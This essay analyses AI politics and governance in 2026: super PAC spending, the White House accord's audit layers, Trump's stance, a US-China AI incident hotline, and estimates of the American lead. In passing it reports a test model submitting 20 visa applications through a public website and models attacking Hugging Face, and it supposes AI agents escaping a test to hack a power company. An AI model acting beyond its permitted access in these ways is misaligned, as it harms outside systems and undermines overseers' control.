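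Anthropic's $40 million gift was less than eight hours of its revenue at the second-quarter rate. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports concern that the gift could revive the company's feud with the White House.

Voters could not easily see where the money came from. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that committees on both sides used generic names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, which both belong to the Public First network.

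### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the favourite. Bores said in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) that the industry sounded terrified of him. The attack helped his campaign at first.

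Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept a leading author of AI law out of Congress without replacing him with an opponent of regulation.

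The group also lost future donations. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, also said he would give no more. Employee pressure, which also drives Amodei's race to the top, seems to have led Brockman, OpenAI's president, to give less to a group that fights regulation.

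OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act. Six months later, a committee funded by its president, Greg Brockman, helped defeat the law's co-author. Brockman gave the money personally, so his gift doesn't prove that the company was insincere. But its leaders' spending gives a different impression of OpenAI than its policy statements do.

### What the money bought

AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. That is less than the combined totals in the table, which include other kinds of spending, such as money for governors' races. Sataua lists the most competitive contests, including these:

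| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | None listed | Flint lost |
| Florida, 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
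| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These figures overstate Leading the Future's success, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge calculated a week before the election that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The primaries were a better test, and Leading the Future helped several candidates in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois win nominations, as Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported.

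Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that the industry's committees failed while the safety committees "won big". He is probably right that members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Graham's loss in South Carolina was embarrassing for the industry, since Trump had won the state by 18 points and her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Hashim overlooks Montana when he calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered. Public First also lost its most expensive race, and its candidate in Florida lost despite receiving three times as much from it as his opponent received from Leading the Future.

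The national swing to the Democrats explains many of these results better than AI does. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and Hashim himself doubts that AI decided many votes. Even so, voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

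Campaign spending also failed to secure lasting agreement from politicians. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then publicly supported state AI rules. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

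The industry's committees may still get some of what they paid for, because stopping a law is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future also had just over $20 million left to spend when the campaign ended.

### How this differs from oil money

The sociologist Robert Brulle found in *The Climate Lobby* (2018) that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016, or nearly $120 million a year. The two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent about as much as that yearly average on one round of elections. Because lobbying and election spending differ, the balance between the two sides is more informative than the totals. Brulle found that fossil-fuel, transport and electricity companies together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. In 2026 Public First spent slightly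 more than Leading the Future. Even if Meta's committees spent everything they had prepared, the side that wanted lighter rules would have spent less than twice as much as the other side.

Oil companies were not completely united either. In the 1990s many belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which fought the Kyoto Protocol, but BP and Shell left before the decade ended. Both still made nearly all their money from fossil fuels. No large oil producer gave tens of millions of dollars to a group campaigning for strict limits on its own product, whereas Anthropic has done roughly that.

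The messages also differ. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, while Leading the Future mostly argues about who should make the rules. Andreessen has dismissed fears that AI will kill people, but Brockman shares some of the worries of the people he spends money to oppose. Opponents of regulation cite China in both debates, complaining that Kyoto left it out and warning that AI regulation would let it win.

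The split among AI developers has limits. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, and neither campaigns to stop its development. They disagree mainly over how much power the government should have to inspect and delay new models. Meta has consistently funded efforts to secure lighter rules, and Anthropic has funded efforts to secure stricter ones. OpenAI has supported some laws while its president funded a group that opposed the legislators who wrote them.

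Investors do not divide politically along the same lines as the companies they invest in. Google held a stake in Anthropic in 2024 and still objected to SB 1047. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm owns shares in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies, contributed $116 million to the 2026 elections, mainly for Republicans. A venture capital firm has less reason than a founder to fear a disaster at one company. It can lose only what it invested, a success may repay that a hundred times over, and it bears almost none of the damage to outsiders.

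Chip makers have even less reason to want a slowdown, because they profit whichever developer wins. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia has also fought limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Anthropic wants the government to tighten them. Safety may matter to Anthropic here, but each company's position would also help its business. Nvidia would lose customers under stricter limits, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors would lose access to the chips they need to catch up.

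## What governments gain and risk

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China, but the US government decides whether the sales go ahead. It could also limit how fast American companies develop AI. It has a better reason to do so than any one company, because a disaster that barely touched a developer's staff could hurt millions of Americans.

Suppose a swarm of AI agents did $500 billion of damage to computer systems, spread across countries in proportion to their economic output. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output, so it would lose about $130 billion. Britain would lose about $17 billion. The developer might lose very little unless the victims sued.

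### Why governments also race

Governments also want better AI because it could strengthen their armed forces and their ability to break into an enemy's computers. It brings economic growth too. If AI raised American output by 1%, or a little over $300 billion a year, the federal government would collect roughly $50 billion of that in tax.

Harm abroad counts for much less, because foreigners don't vote. In the example, other countries would bear $370 billion of the damage, and an American president would have little electoral reason to prevent it.

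Politicians also leave office. A 1% annual chance of an AI disaster would add up to 26% over the next 30 years, but only about 2% before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. The investment and rising share prices come while he is still president.

Some people conclude that companies weigh the future better than politicians do, because owners can sell their stake and its price depends on what buyers expect. A farmer about to retire could earn an extra $50,000 by exhausting the soil in the last season. But if that lowered the farm's sale price by $200,000, the farmer would look after the soil. Similarly, if investors expect trouble in ten years, the shares that founders hope to sell next year are worth less today, whereas an official in a final term has no comparable stake to sell.

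This argument applies to costs that the company's future owners will have to pay, just as the buyer of a farm has to pay to restore depleted soil. The buyer of an AI company doesn't have to pay for the damage its models do to outsiders unless a court holds the company liable. Share prices also give little warning of human extinction, because investors who predicted it correctly would not be alive to use their profits.

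Politicians also look further ahead sometimes, because their parties want to win the next election and voters can choose candidates who care about later generations. Elections would be pointless if officials only ever served themselves. Companies are probably better at protecting their own future profits, but governments have more reason to protect everyone else in the country. A government can use companies' concern for profit to protect the public by making developers pay for harm or insure against it, since share prices would then reflect more of the danger.

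### Trump's answer to the developers

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on slowing AI, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that guardrails were possible but suggested none.

The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump soon dismissed AI developers' warnings as a hoax. He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant the question to raise suspicion, but the developers' call for regulation could equally be evidence that they were sincere, because a purely selfish company would rarely ask for such rules.

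David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, pointed out that developers could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That gives them a selfish reason to be careful even without new rules, though only a weak reason to guard against the largest disasters.

Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, disagreed with him. Hassett called Amodei's proposals "actually pretty sensible" and thought giving independent observers access to the models could set an example for other companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*.

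In June the government had also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. No law covered AI safety, so they used export controls. The administration was therefore willing to cost an American company sales when it believed in the danger. In September, however, Trump did not believe that AI could escape human control.

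### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the head of the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits, which Infosecurity Magazine describes. The promises had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed on those in the last column.

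| Layer | Its purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | To assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
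| Independent committee of the board | To oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

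Business Standard points out that the accord leaves room for future laws but doesn't create a common auditor or a standard test. Each company hires its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The AI auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

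The promises probably require little change from Anthropic and OpenAI, since both already had safety teams and had agreed to admit outside evaluators. They require more of xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so forming one by the end of December would be a real change. But none of the four layers limits the speed of development, so a company could race ahead of its rivals without breaking the accord.

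### What the government has done since

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing published at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Clayton had said in an earlier interview that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries.

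The task force took a firmer line within days. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. Officials processed none of them. The task force then told AI companies to report and fix such incidents, and described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But the task force did not specify how it would enforce the order or punish a company that ignored it, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

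On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity, biological dangers, and control of the models themselves. Control is on the list even though the president had dismissed fears of losing it only a month earlier.

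The administration has therefore become more involved since September without slowing anyone down. Its first real test will come if a company misses a deadline or an auditor finds a serious fault in a model the company wants to release.

### China's reaction

The Chinese government also rejected a slowdown. State media treated Amodei's proposal as a plan to hold China back. The blogger Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, as calling it an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI.

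The newspaper's experts made a similar case, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that any American company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. These were not official statements, but China has good reasons to be suspicious. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on the output of American models. His plan would also have American companies slow down by no more than their lead.

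China's AI rules are stricter than American federal law in some respects. On 14 September, China updated its AI safety framework to reduce the risk that someone uses AI against its political system, official ideology or critical infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that these safeguards are not meant to hold back Chinese developers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, found that China's AI policy depends mainly on economic growth and the leadership's confidence in the country's technology. China regulated lightly from 2017, cracked down on technology companies from 2020, then loosened its rules from 2022 to help the economy and catch up technologically. DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence while growth was still weak, which made the government's next move hard to predict.

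Chinese companies also influence the rules. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* describes how officials softened earlier rules on generative AI between the draft and the final version. Draft rules on AI companions would require developers to use training data that reflects "core socialist values", and the article predicts that officials will soften these rules too.

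Even so, China has accepted some commercial cost. In *AI in Chains*, Qi cites an argument that strict regulation has seriously slowed the spread of AI by Chinese companies. The government seems most willing to give up commercial gains for safety when AI threatens its own rule, a harm that would fall almost entirely on the government.

### A hotline for incidents

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

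Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to China's vice-premier a week earlier. He was worried about cyberattacks, the misuse of AI in biology, faulty autonomous systems and threats to infrastructure. But the governments did not explain what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI and had mostly discussed what to call it.

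The hotline could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, China might think it was under attack. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. Both countries would benefit and neither would have to give up any capability, so the agreement was easy to make.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, but nothing more demanding. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, as Xi flew home, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had no wish to share its technology. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

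### Britain and the European Union

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

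Britain has a strong interest in such an agreement. It is exposed to the danger but has less to gain from the race, because Google owns its most important AI developer, DeepMind. It also can't do much by itself. In the earlier example, Britain would bear about 3% of the damage from a global cyberattack, and most of the companies that might cause one are in other countries.

But a government gives up little by proposing a compact. In September a parliamentary committee called for a British law on AI, which could bind DeepMind's laboratories in London. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). A new law might drive research abroad, so there is a case for waiting. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot force its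 members to do anything.

The European Union adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of it. The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready, and it wanted to reduce costs for European companies.

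The main duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, and the Commission did not propose to delay them. Many European companies would have to pay to comply with the rules on high-risk uses, whereas the rules for the most powerful models fall mostly on American developers. A government may find it easier to be strict when foreign companies bear most of the cost.

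### Does a country that slows down lose?

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Sacks once argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so every month counted. Trump says the lead is at least a year. The argument against slowing down assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and overtake American ones.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, tested this assumption. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind the best American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow the Americans. They follow partly through distillation, training a model on a more capable model's answers. They also learn which methods have worked, and buy training data a few months later, when it is cheaper.

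The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation seems to let Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap.

Suppose that following always halves the gap, so the American lead is 6.5 months when it would otherwise be 13. If American developers work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers' own research continues at full speed, the Americans make six months of progress instead of 12. The gap without following shrinks to seven months, and following halves that to 3.5. A second year at half speed would reduce the lead to about two weeks. If the Chinese gained nothing from following, a 6.5-month lead would almost disappear in the first year.

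A limit on computing power might also reduce the American lead less than it seems. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives American laboratories an underlying lead of 13 months, each of the four doublings in that advantage adds a little over three months. Giving up half their computing power would therefore reduce that lead by about three months, or a quarter.

ChinaTalk also considers longer delays before release. If American companies kept each model private for another six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. The delay would allow more testing before the public got the model, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratory, where the models that attacked Hugging Face were running.

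These estimates are uncertain. Researchers have little direct evidence of how much distillation helps, and they date models by public release, although American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest. Anthropic reports that its latest defences have cut the data available for distillation by 90–99%. If these defences keep working, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would affect them less.

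Software engineering is the most worrying exception, because Chinese models are closest to American ones there and AI would need that skill to build its own successors. If AI began to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might become far more valuable, and losing three months could matter more than it does today.

Still, the figures suggest that the United States could take modest precautions without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that safety rules cost too little to change the outcome of the race. Lifland estimates that the 60–90 day wait Amodei wants would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, which is well within the American lead. If Chinese developers also slowed because they had less to copy, restraining American companies would reduce the danger from both countries.

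The US government may never feel far enough ahead to pace AI development. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China matters more than the measured gap.

In November the Commerce Department acted to widen the American lead over China. A new rule requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before giving Chinese companies access to large numbers of advanced American chips. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, might have to wait more than a year between major models instead of six months. A wider lead would make it safer for the United States to slow down, but so far the administration has used its lead as a reason to keep going.

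### Could the two countries make a treaty?

An AI treaty would need fewer parties than a climate treaty, which can do little if the large developing countries stay out. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, five are American, three are Chinese, and one, Mistral, is French. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could therefore cover nearly all the companies at the frontier, at least until the necessary computing power became cheap enough for others.

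Checking compliance would be harder for AI than for climate change. Governments can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but they could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Counting all the chips a country uses is also difficult, because some are rented abroad or smuggled. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that China rented about a fifth of its AI computing power abroad, after putting the share at more than a third in April. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* puts it at nearly a quarter, and reports that smuggled chips supply a further fifth.

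A country could also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a climate agreement. When Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, it avoided the expense of cutting emissions but gained no power over the countries that stayed. A country that secretly kept developing AI might win a military advantage that the others could never reverse. But it would also increase its own risk of disaster, whereas Canada's extra emissions made almost no difference to Canada's climate. A government that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason to keep its promise, but neither Trump nor Xi has said he would slow down if the other did.

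The United States could use its chip controls like the ozone treaty's trade ban, by offering to relax them in return for limits that inspectors could check. The controls currently apply whatever China does about safety, so China would still be unable to buy the best chips even if its government slowed its developers.
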